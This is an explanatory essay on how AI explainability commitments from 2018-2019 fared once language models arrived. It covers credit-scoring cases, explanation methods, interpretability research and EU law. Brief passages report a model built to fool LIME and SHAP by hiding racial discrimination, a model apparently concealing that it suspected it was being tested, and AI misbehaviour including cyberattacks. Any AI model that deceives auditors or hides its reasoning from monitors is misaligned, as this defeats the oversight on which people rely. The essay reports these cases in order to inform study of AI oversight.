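# What happened to the explainability commitments of 2018 and 2019 after large language models arrived

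## What was promised in 2018 and 2019, and why

In AI policy, explainability is the idea that people should be able to understand an artificial intelligence system or its outputs. Around 2018 and 2019, technology companies, governments and international bodies made public explainability commitments, binding or voluntary, in ethics codes, guidelines and laws. Most of these commitments were written with software that scores or sorts people in mind. Within four years, the best-known AI systems were chatbots that write text on almost any subject, and the commitments were still in force.

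### Models that score and models that write

In machine learning, a model is a program that turns inputs into outputs by doing arithmetic with stored numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It runs the model on examples, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times.

An imaginary lender uses a model with two weights, adding two points for every £10,000 of income and subtracting three for every missed payment. The lender grants loans at five points or more, so it refuses an applicant with an income of £40,000 and two missed payments, who scores 8 − 6 = 2. Anyone who has the weights can give her a decision-level explanation, an account of why this one decision was made; in this case, that her income added eight points and her missed payments subtracted six. They can also give her a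 counterfactual explanation, an account of what would have had to be different for her to get the loan. With one missed payment, she would have scored five and been accepted.

A neural network replaces the single sum with layers of such sums. Each layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, W a table of weights, b a list of constants and f a simple non-linear function (a common choice turns every negative number into zero). The next layer takes h as its input, and a deep network has many layers. Because f is non-linear, a missed payment no longer has a fixed effect. It may count heavily against one applicant and not at all against another, depending on everything else in the file. Engineers call such a network opaque because they can print all of its millions of weights and still be unable to say, in terms an applicant would recognise, why it turned her down.

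Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the term "black box" both to models too complex for an observer to follow and to models whose internals the observer cannot access. By this definition, even a formula with two weights is a black box if it is kept secret.

A language model is a deep network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) describes how hundreds of billions of parameters act together to produce a probability for each possible next word, which the program uses to build its response word by word. A 300-word answer therefore comes from several hundred predictions, each of which depends on the text so far. The lender's model takes a short list of named inputs and produces one output about a person, whereas a language model accepts any text and its output need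 not be a judgment about anyone.

This makes it harder to say what an explanation would explain. Ehsan and Riedl asked ChatGPT to summarise one of their own papers. The summary gave invented author names and described the paper's framework as having three dimensions instead of two. The second error was so plausible that one of them almost missed it. An explanation of that error could address the choice of a single word, the training data, or the general tendency of such models to make things up.

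The two sorts of model also tend to differ in who wants the explanation. The refused applicant is an affected person, someone about whom an AI system's output is used, and she never touches the software. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, and the firm that built the system is the developer. With a chatbot, the person who wants the explanation is usually the one typing. But a lender can also paste a loan application into a language model and ask for a recommendation, and an applicant refused this way has the same interest in the reasons.

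### Why explanation became a demand

The pressure for explainability came from decisions about individuals. Mittelstadt lists employment, parole and creditworthiness, and observes that people expect to be able to understand the reasons for a decision that affects someone's livelihood.

COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal courts and sold by the company Northpointe, rates defendants from one to ten on their risk of reoffending. It uses 137 questions that defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they faced new charges within two years. Among black defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9 per cent had been labelled higher risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe disputed the analysis.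 It told the reporters that its formula included education and employment but kept the calculation secret, so neither defendants nor outsiders could find out what caused the disparity.

Two months later, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when ruling out probation, and imposed six years of confinement in all. Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of the score because the company treated its workings as a trade secret. The court answered that he had seen a list of the 21 questions and answers behind the score, could correct any wrong answers, and could dispute the result. It acknowledged that nothing he had received explained how the program turned the answers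 into a number. It held that judges could keep using COMPAS as long as the score did not determine the severity of a sentence and was not the deciding factor in whether an offender could be supervised in the community. Every report containing a score also had to warn the judge about the tool's limits, including the developer's refusal to disclose how it weighs the factors.

Other cases came from welfare, hiring and lending. In 2016 Australia's government began automatically issuing welfare debts based on averaged yearly income, and many recipients could not work out why they owed the money. In 2018 the press reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting model that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". US law had required lenders to give refused applicants a statement of reasons since the 1970s, and more complex credit models made that duty harder to meet. Some lawyers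 also read the rules on automated decisions in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as a right to an explanation, though others disagreed.

Deep learning had little to do with the difficulty in several of these cases. The Australian scheme used simple averaging. Loomis could not get an explanation because the formula was a trade secret, and Northpointe could have removed that obstacle by publishing it. Anyone drafting a principle with his case in mind could reasonably suppose that explanation depended mainly on a developer's willingness to provide it.

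### How widespread the promise was

Two content analyses measured how often documents from the period included explainability. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared thirty-six prominent documents, identified forty-seven principles and grouped them under eight themes. One theme covered transparency and explainability, and 94 per cent of the documents included at least one principle from it. Roughly three quarters included explainability as a separate principle.

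Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed guidelines more widely in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*. No database of such guidelines existed, so they adapted a protocol for systematic reviews. They checked four web pages of links to guidelines, ran six Google searches, screening up to 200 results for each, and followed the references in the documents they found. They monitored for new documents until 23 April 2019 and ended with 84, in five languages. One researcher tagged all the relevant passages, producing 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped these into eleven broader principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents, and no principle appeared in all of them.

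The figure of 73 covers more than promises to explain AI decisions, because Jobin and colleagues put explainability, interpretability (how far people can understand a model's internal workings) and "other acts of communication and disclosure" under the same code. That code would include both a company's promise to say when it uses AI and a promise to give reasons to every person its system turned down. The documents also disagreed about what to disclose (source code, data use, the system's limitations, who is responsible for it, or investments in AI) and how to achieve transparency. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions. One guideline departed from the trend by proposing to make sure that AI meets public expectations instead of demanding that people understand it.

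Fjeld and colleagues' separate tally for explainability is the better evidence here, but it rests on a smaller set of documents that they chose for prominence. Both counts give a statute, a discussion paper and a corporate web page equal weight, and neither measures whether anybody ever received an explanation. The documents are also not independent, since drafters read and borrowed from earlier drafts, so the 73 mentions represent far fewer than 73 separate judgements that transparency matters. The samples overlap too, so adding them would count some texts twice.

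Larger or later reviews have not removed these problems. *An exploratory qualitative analysis of AI ethics guidelines* covers 70 documents from 2017 to 2020 and again finds that transparency is among the values they invoke most, and that they do not adequately define "ethics" and related terms. A review of 200 documents from 37 countries still had a small sample skewed by language, according to its researchers' summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The Atlantic Council's *Getting from commitment to content in AI and data ethics* (August 2021) is about turning broad commitments to justice and explainability into specific ones, and uses informed consent in medical ethics as an example of how a field does this.

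The counts show that by early 2019 an organisation publishing AI principles would very probably include something about transparency, and often about explanation. How much each organisation promised can only be judged from its own text.

### Two technical changes, several years apart

The drafters of 2018 and 2019 made their promises when opaque systems were already in wide use. *Usable XAI* (2024) distinguishes three eras: classical machine learning, when fairly simple methods such as decision trees dominated; deep learning; and the present era of large language models. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) The promises date from the middle of the deep learning era. Deep networks had taken over image recognition after 2012, and by 2018 they were standard in speech recognition and translation. Jenna Burrell and Zachary Lipton, both of whom Mittelstadt cites, had written about the opacity of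 machine learning models in 2016.

General-purpose language models were not yet in public use when these commitments were made. Some of the commitments did address chatbots. For example, the 84 documents in Jobin and colleagues' sample include Microsoft's 2018 guidelines for developers of conversational AI. But chatbots then mostly handled narrow tasks such as customer queries.

- April 2016: The European Union adopts the General Data Protection Regulation.
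- May 2016: ProPublica publishes its analysis of COMPAS.
- July 2016: The Supreme Court of Wisconsin decides Loomis's case.
- June 2017: Google researchers describe the transformer, the network design behind later language models.
- May 2018: The European regulation begins to apply.
- June 2018: Google publishes its AI principles; Microsoft already has a set of its own.
- January 2019: Researchers, most of them at Google, present the model card, a short document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits.
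- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2, a language model that can write several coherent paragraphs.
- April 2019: The European Commission's expert group publishes its ethics guidelines, and Jobin and colleagues close their search.
- May 2019: The member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, adopt AI principles.
- Mid-2020: OpenAI introduces GPT-3, a far larger model, and offers paid access to it.
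- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public.

Ehsan and Riedl argue that language models have made the black box harder to open because they are far more complex than their predecessors and because companies keep them on their own servers, where outsiders can send questions but cannot inspect the weights. Both reasons hold for many leading systems, but neither is a new kind of problem. Deep networks were already too complex to understand by inspection, and Northpointe had already kept outsiders from examining how COMPAS worked. Closed access is also a business decision that not every company makes. By 2024 Meta, whose assistant is one of Ehsan and Riedl's examples, had published the weights of its Llama models.

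The sharper change since 2018 is that models have become general-purpose. A lender's model has one job, so someone drafting a commitment could picture the person it would affect. A chatbot has no fixed list of uses, so a promise to explain "the decision" may not refer to any particular decision. *Usable XAI* concludes from the scale of language models that complete transparency, which researchers in earlier eras aimed for, looks increasingly out of reach in the immediate future. That is a reason to doubt the most ambitious form of the promise, but it does not settle what a lender can tell a refused applicant.

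### Four questions to ask of any commitment

Two organisations can both promise "explainable AI" and owe entirely different things to different people. Four questions bring the difference out.

*Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) repeats a standard definition of explainable AI that begins "Given an audience", and what an explanation must do depends on that audience. Engineers want to find faults. A doctor using a diagnostic system wants to know when to overrule it, and a regulator wants evidence of compliance. A person affected by a system wants to know what happened to her. Ehsan and Riedl report that most explanation tools in use serve engineers, so a company may be able to explain its systems well to its own staff without explaining them to the public at all.

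Mittelstadt separates questions about how a model works, or how it reached a particular output, from questions about how people designed, tested and govern it. In 2020, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute went further and listed six kinds of explanation: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for the system, what data went into it, and the steps its operators took on fairness, on safety and performance, and on social impact. Only the rationale would tell a loan applicant why the lender refused her.

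An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. Faithful explanations are less common than one might expect, because much of what researchers call an explanation is, as Mittelstadt notes, a second, simpler model that approximates the first, sometimes only for a narrow range of cases. Ehsan and Riedl defend explanations produced without looking inside the model. They argue that people explain themselves usefully without access to their own neurons, and that advice drawn from a system's inputs and outputs can help a user decide when to trust it. They may well be right for that purpose, but the argument is much weaker for someone contesting a decision, since a plausible but false reason would lead her to dispute something that played no part in the outcome.

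Ehsan and Riedl use "actionability" to mean what a recipient can do with an explanation, such as change the inputs, contest a decision or learn when to rely on a system. In a case ProPublica reported, a Wisconsin judge saw Paul Zilly's high COMPAS scores, threw out a plea deal for a year in county jail and sent him to prison for two years for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. On appeal, Zilly's lawyer called Tim Brennan, who had created COMPAS, and Brennan testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the term to 18 months. Brennan's testimony about the purpose of COMPAS helped Zilly without anyone having to examine the formula.

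These questions help distinguish what Loomis requested from what the court ordered. He wanted to know how the factors were actually weighted so that he could challenge his score. The court instead required a list of general cautions for the judge, to help the judge decide how much to rely on the score. Those cautions may have been useful, and the court had reasons for thinking them sufficient, but they did not give Loomis the weighting he had asked for.

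### Four things that can happen to a commitment

Suppose a bank promised in 2018 to tell every rejected loan applicant the main reasons for its decision. Some years later, it starts using a language model to make these decisions and revises its policy.

The commitment is *kept* if the duty stays the same, even if the wording changes. The new policy might read "each unsuccessful applicant will receive the principal grounds for our decision", which still gives the applicant as much as the old one did.

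It is *qualified* if the same duty stands with an added condition. The bank now promises the main reasons "where technically feasible".

A commitment is *replaced* if a different duty appears under the old name. For example, a bank's policy might still have a section headed "Explainability", but the bank now uses it to promise an annual document on how it tests its model, and refused applicants get a link to that document.

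It is *removed* if no duty remains. The bank deletes the section and puts nothing in its place.

The label for each case depends on what the refused applicant could ask for before the revision and what she can ask for after it. Headings are a poor guide, since the bank that replaced its promise kept the same heading. The four labels do not rank the outcomes from best to worst. A qualified promise gives the applicant nothing if the bank decides that explaining a language model's output is never feasible, whereas the annual document might at least help a journalist or a regulator. The labels describe only what organisations wrote, and a bank can leave the wording of its promise unchanged for years without sending any applicant a reason.

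## Techniques for explaining a model, and why they fitted language models badly

A company that promised explainable AI in 2018 could turn to techniques that researchers had built for models that score. A loan refusal shows what these techniques produce. Suppose the imaginary lender now uses three inputs:

score = 2 × income (in units of €10,000) − 3 × missed payments + years in current job

The lender approves anyone who scores 6 or more. An applicant who earns €30,000, has missed one payment and has been in her job for two years scores 6 − 3 + 2 = 5, so the lender refuses her.

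An engineer could explain this by comparing her with the average applicant, who scores 11.

| Input | Average applicant | This applicant | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €40,000 | €30,000 | −2 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Years in job | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Score | 11 | 5 | −6 |

This is a feature attribution, which divides the model's output among its inputs according to how much each one raised or lowered it. The shares depend on whom she is compared with. If the other person has the same income and job tenure but no missed payments, and scores 8, the missed payment accounts for the entire gap between their scores.

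The engineer could also give her a counterfactual explanation. With no missed payment she would have scored 8, and with an income of €35,000 she would have scored exactly 6. A third year in the job would also have been enough. All three are true, but some are less useful to her because she cannot undo a missed payment and may not be able to get a raise.

### When the model is not a simple sum

The table was easy to fill in because each input had a fixed effect. Suppose the lender subtracts two more points when an applicant has both a missed payment and less than three years in the job. The applicant now scores 3, eight points below average, and it is unclear which input to attribute the extra two points to.

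The economist Lloyd Shapley solved a problem of this kind in 1953, when he worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Applied to the loan, his method starts from the average applicant and changes one input at a time to the refused applicant's value. It does this in every possible order and averages the effect of each input:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

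Here φᵢ is the share of input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the refused applicant's values and the others keep the average ones. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The missed payment lowers the score by three points if it changes before job tenure and by five if it changes after, so its share is the average, four. Job tenure gets two by the same reasoning and income keeps its two, so the shares add up to eight.

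Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee brought Shapley values into general use in machine learning in 2017 with a method called SHAP. Calculating each input's share of a prediction exactly requires considering every possible group of inputs. Three inputs form eight groups, but thirty form more than a billion, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample of groups.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the application and has the model score each one. It then fits a plain weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe how the model scores applications similar to this one and may be quite wrong for others.

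For counterfactuals, the standard reference is *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, which appeared in 2017. Their method searches for an altered application x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises x′ if the model's output f(x′) is far from the desired result y′, and the second penalises x′ if it is far from the real application x. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Wachter and her co-authors wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better result. They also noted that a company could provide all this without disclosing its model. Northpointe could have told Loomis which different answers would have lowered his COMPAS score while keeping its formula secret, although he would not have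 learned the weights he asked for.

The difficult part is choosing the distance function d. Somebody has to decide whether €5,000 of income is a bigger change than a year in a job, and that choice determines which counterfactual the applicant is given.

### Known faults

Different methods can give different explanations of the same decision. LIME alters its copies at random, so even two runs of LIME may differ. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited those copies by building a model that discriminated by race on real applications but used a harmless input whenever it detected an altered copy. The explanations then pointed mostly to the harmless input, and a company could hide discrimination in the same way.

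Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to measure how much such faults matter under the European Union's AI Act of 2024. They marked ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether an explanation names only inputs that influenced the output, and whether similar cases get similar explanations. A legal expert among them worked out which properties each part of the Act requires. They read Article 86, which gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation, as requiring faithfulness, robustness and brevity. SHAP scored 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 on these, and its average of 0.8 was the best of the ten. The same formula gives LIME 0.4. DiCE, a tool for finding counterfactuals, got the lowest possible mark for stability because its suggestions change from run to run.

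SHAP's full marks for faithfulness apply to exact Shapley values, and the estimates that engineers commonly use can be less faithful. ChatGPT proposed the initial marks, and the researchers changed every one after going back to the literature. The final scores are three specialists' judgement of published work, without any test on refused applicants. Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove legal compliance. I trust the gap between SHAP and LIME more than the figure of 0.8.

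Even a perfect attribution would not show whether the decision was right. The three points for a missed payment are a faithful account of the formula even if three is not a sensible penalty or the bank recorded the payment incorrectly. An explanation that accurately reports a model's bias is also faithful. The attribution does tell the applicant that the missed payment counted, so she knows to check the record.

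### The same application, written as a letter

Suppose the lender pastes the applicant's letter and the lending policy into a language model and asks it to recommend approval or refusal. The facts about the applicant have not changed, but nearly every step of the explanation becomes harder.

The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A letter and policy of 300 words come to roughly 400 tokens, so an attribution method has to divide responsibility among hundreds of inputs, compared with three for the formula. Shapley's method would have to consider 2⁴⁰⁰ groups of tokens, a number with 121 digits. The sum "€30,000" may span several tokens, and a share for "000" means nothing to the applicant. An engineer can group the tokens into phrases, but the shares then depend on the grouping.

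There is also no average letter to compare hers with. Deleting the sentence about the missed payment produces a letter that doesn't mention missed payments, rather than one from someone with a clean record, and the omission itself may affect the model's output.

The model also outputs probabilities for the next token instead of a single score. These might be 55 per cent for "refuse" and 45 per cent for "approve", and the software usually picks between them at random in those proportions, so the same letter can get a different answer on a second run. The lender could remove most of this randomness by always taking the likelier word. But if the model writes an analysis before its verdict, the verdict also depends on that analysis, and an attribution would have to trace each word of the analysis back through all the text before it.

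Wording can matter too. Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that changes to a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing and separators, could shift the accuracy of one version of Meta's Llama 2 by up to 76 percentage points on a task. Newer models are probably steadier, but nothing in their design guarantees that two letters with the same meaning get the same treatment. The smallest edit that reverses a recommendation could therefore be a comma, and a counterfactual explanation that said so would be accurate but useless to the applicant.

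Finally, the lender has no complete list of factors. Only the three inputs affect the formula's result. A language model processes the applicant's name, spelling and address along with her income, and it may infer things she never wrote. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal numbers can reveal a user's gender or occupation where the context only implies it. This does not prove that the model uses the information in its answer, but it means a lender cannot rule out gender as a factor just by deleting the line that states it.

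Language models do contain something that looks like a ready-made attribution. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, set out the mechanism, called attention, as

Z = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

For each token, the model compares a list of numbers called a query (a row of Q) with a key of length d for every token (the rows of K). The softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to one, and the output Z mixes the tokens' values V in those proportions. A large weight on a token doesn't establish that the token was the reason for the model's prediction, because the model repeats this process in many layers, and after the first layer each position already carries information from other tokens. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that they could often change the attention weights of earlier, smaller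 networks drastically and get nearly the same prediction.

The lender can recover part of the old explanation by experiment. It could keep the letter fixed, change only the number of missed payments, and run each version a hundred times. If the model refuses the loan 80 times with one missed payment and 30 times with none, the lender has learned something useful to the applicant. But the lender still has to guess which facts to test. Where a language model is one component of a larger system, Ehsan and Riedl suggest examining what passes between the components, such as which documents a search tool gave the model before it answered. This can reveal that the model received the wrong document, but it can't show how the model used a correct one.

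### Rudin's argument for simple models

In May 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that engineers should avoid the difficulty when the stakes are high. An interpretable model, in her sense, is one that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or the lender's formula.

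Rudin first argues that if a simple explanation were faithful to a complex model in every case, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model for only 90 per cent of applicants misdescribes its decisions about the other 10 per cent, and nobody can easily tell which applicants those are.

Second, a simple model usually loses little or no accuracy when the data come as meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin's example was a set of rules that predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no rearrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which has 137 questions and a secret formula. Rudin also argued more generally that where many different models predict about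 equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

I find this convincing for credit scoring, where lenders already hold the data in columns, but much information does not come that way. Somebody has to choose the columns for a letter or a doctor's note, and simple models have generally done much worse than deep networks on raw text and images. Rudin recognised that images were harder and was working on networks that explain a classification by showing similar examples. Simple models can also become hard to follow as they grow, since a list of 500 rules is difficult to understand even if each rule is clear.

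As a compromise, the lender could use a language model to extract the three figures from the letter and let the formula make the decision. If the model wrongly extracted two missed payments, the applicant could see the mistake and correct it. This keeps the decision-level explanation of 2018 intact, but it only works where the lender can say in advance what should count. Nobody can write an equivalent formula for a chatbot that helps with tasks as different as homework and tax returns.

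### From DARPA's programme to research on neurons

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had assumed that more accurate kinds of model were less explainable, and its 2016 call for proposals included a chart showing this. Rudin reproduced the chart and objected that it was not based on real data. The Explainable AI programme that followed ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to produce models that stayed accurate and that users could understand, trust to the right degree and manage effectively. Users were supposed to be able to find out why a system had done one thing and not another, and when it was likely to fail.

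The programme funded research on two kinds of task. In one, an analyst decided which of a system's findings in images, video or other data deserved attention, and in the other, an operator worked with an autonomous system. Teams had to test their explanations on people, which much of the earlier research had not done. They checked whether users could predict what the system would do, performed the task better, and trusted the system when they should.

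David Gunning, who had set up the programme, and three colleagues reviewed the results in *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program: A retrospective* (2021). Users preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions over systems that gave only decisions, but improving users' performance was harder. Explanations helped when the task was difficult enough for people to need them, and were more useful when the AI was wrong, but the effort of reading them could make users perform worse. The retrospective concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. I think the gap between preference and performance matters most, because customers could tell a company that they like its explanations even if the explanations haven't helped them.

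The programme ended the year before ChatGPT appeared. By then, other researchers were trying to understand the internal workings of neural networks, whether or not the results suited an end user. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the aim of this research as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's abilities well enough to meet concrete scientific and engineering goals.

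A neuron, the obvious place to begin, is a single unit in a layer, and its output is called its activation. Early results included a neuron in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. This was discouraging, because researchers could label every neuron and follow a computation from label to label only if each one responded to a single recognisable thing. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed activations into a larger number of features, with only a few active at a time. They were then studying an approximation of the model, the kind of stand-in Rudin had warned about.

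In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to establish the older view, argued that it was mistaken. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages change with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as one thing.

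In a companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran firmer tests on a different Qwen model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations they were studying each time the model ran, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. They accept that some neurons have multiple unrelated functions.

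In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has so many more in total.

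For explaining one decision, I think the number of active neurons matters more than their share of the total. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested kept 320 of these neurons per layer for each token, so a 400-token application would produce 128,000 activations in every layer. A particular refusal may depend on far fewer, and clear labels would make them easier to find. But the tests measured how well the model predicts text in general, so they don't show that it could give an applicant the reasons for her refusal.

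### Who can use the findings

Two leading research groups have lowered their ambitions. One of them, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could make measurable progress. The team was disappointed with the results of the ambitious work, including its own. It also found that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models carrying out long tasks.

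Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how the team used to aim mainly to fully understand a network's mechanisms and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly. Anthropic has also had to investigate misbehaviour by its models, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, which is another reason for the change.

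Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a tool for inspecting activations. One language model turns a set of activations into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked its findings by other methods. Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested and did not say so.

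People outside the large companies can do some of this on models with published weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons in such models to help an auditor find behaviour that someone had deliberately trained in. The neurons were usually worse at spotting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

All of these methods need access to activations or weights. The developer has that access and can grant it to an outside auditor, and anyone with enough skill and computing power can study an open model. A lender that rents a closed model normally has no such access. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial uses because developers cannot fully set limits on its behaviour. Better interpretability might change that by reassuring a bank or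 its regulator, but a refused applicant might still receive no explanation.

Ehsan and Riedl ask how it would help a high-school student using ChatGPT for homework to know what activates neuron number 2142. A refused loan applicant could ask the same. If an auditor established that the model had represented her missed payment internally just before it wrote "refuse", she still would not know whether an income of €35,000 would have been enough. The lender could get closer to an answer by changing the income in her letter to €35,000 and running the model several more times.

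## The legal right to an explanation of a decision

In the European Union, whether the lender has to run those extra tests depends mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its duties fall on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use someone's personal data. A lender assessing a loan application is normally a controller, even if another company built its model.

### The GDPR and the argument over it

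Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article does not mention an explanation.

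Under the GDPR, an organisation must give a person information when it collects data from them (Article 13), when it gets their data from another source (Article 14), and whenever they ask (Article 15). For the automated decisions described in Article 22, all three articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision", and recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but don't create duties.

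Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that an applicant had a right to be told about the system but not to learn why it refused her. They pointed out that legislators had considered stronger wording for the binding articles and left it out. They also argued that, because an organisation has to give the information in Articles 13 and 14 before it decides anything, that information can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they thought it should have the same meaning.

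Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if people can use it, and that people cannot contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. They also doubted that explaining a system can be separated from explaining its decisions. For example, anyone who has the imaginary lender's formula and an applicant's three figures can work out her result. That argument is weaker for a language model, because nobody can calculate its answer from a general description of it.

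The text left room for both readings. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) still described the right as implicit, although the EU's highest court had already ruled on it.

### SCHUFA: who has to explain

The Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide who owed an explanation before it decided what one must contain. It addressed the first question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what data the agency held on her, SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method. It refused to reveal the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said its business partners made the actual decisions.

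This left her with nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA had the information but maintained that it had made no decision. The lender had made the decision, but the court observed that a lender in that position generally does not have the information.

The court closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision. It read the word "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that calculates it is making an automated decision under Article 22. The agency then needs one of the permitted grounds and has to answer the applicant's request for information.

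OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the ruling came in December 2023. It settled only that SCHUFA's scoring could count as a decision, and the German court still had to decide her case.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to disclose no more than it already had.

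The credit assessment company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand her score. CK tried to have that decision enforced, but the city of Vienna found that the company had already met its obligation, although it had told her nothing new. She went to court again. That court appointed an expert and noticed that the information CK had received suggested very good credit, while the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

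The expert thought CK should receive the data used about her, the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. To let her check these, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

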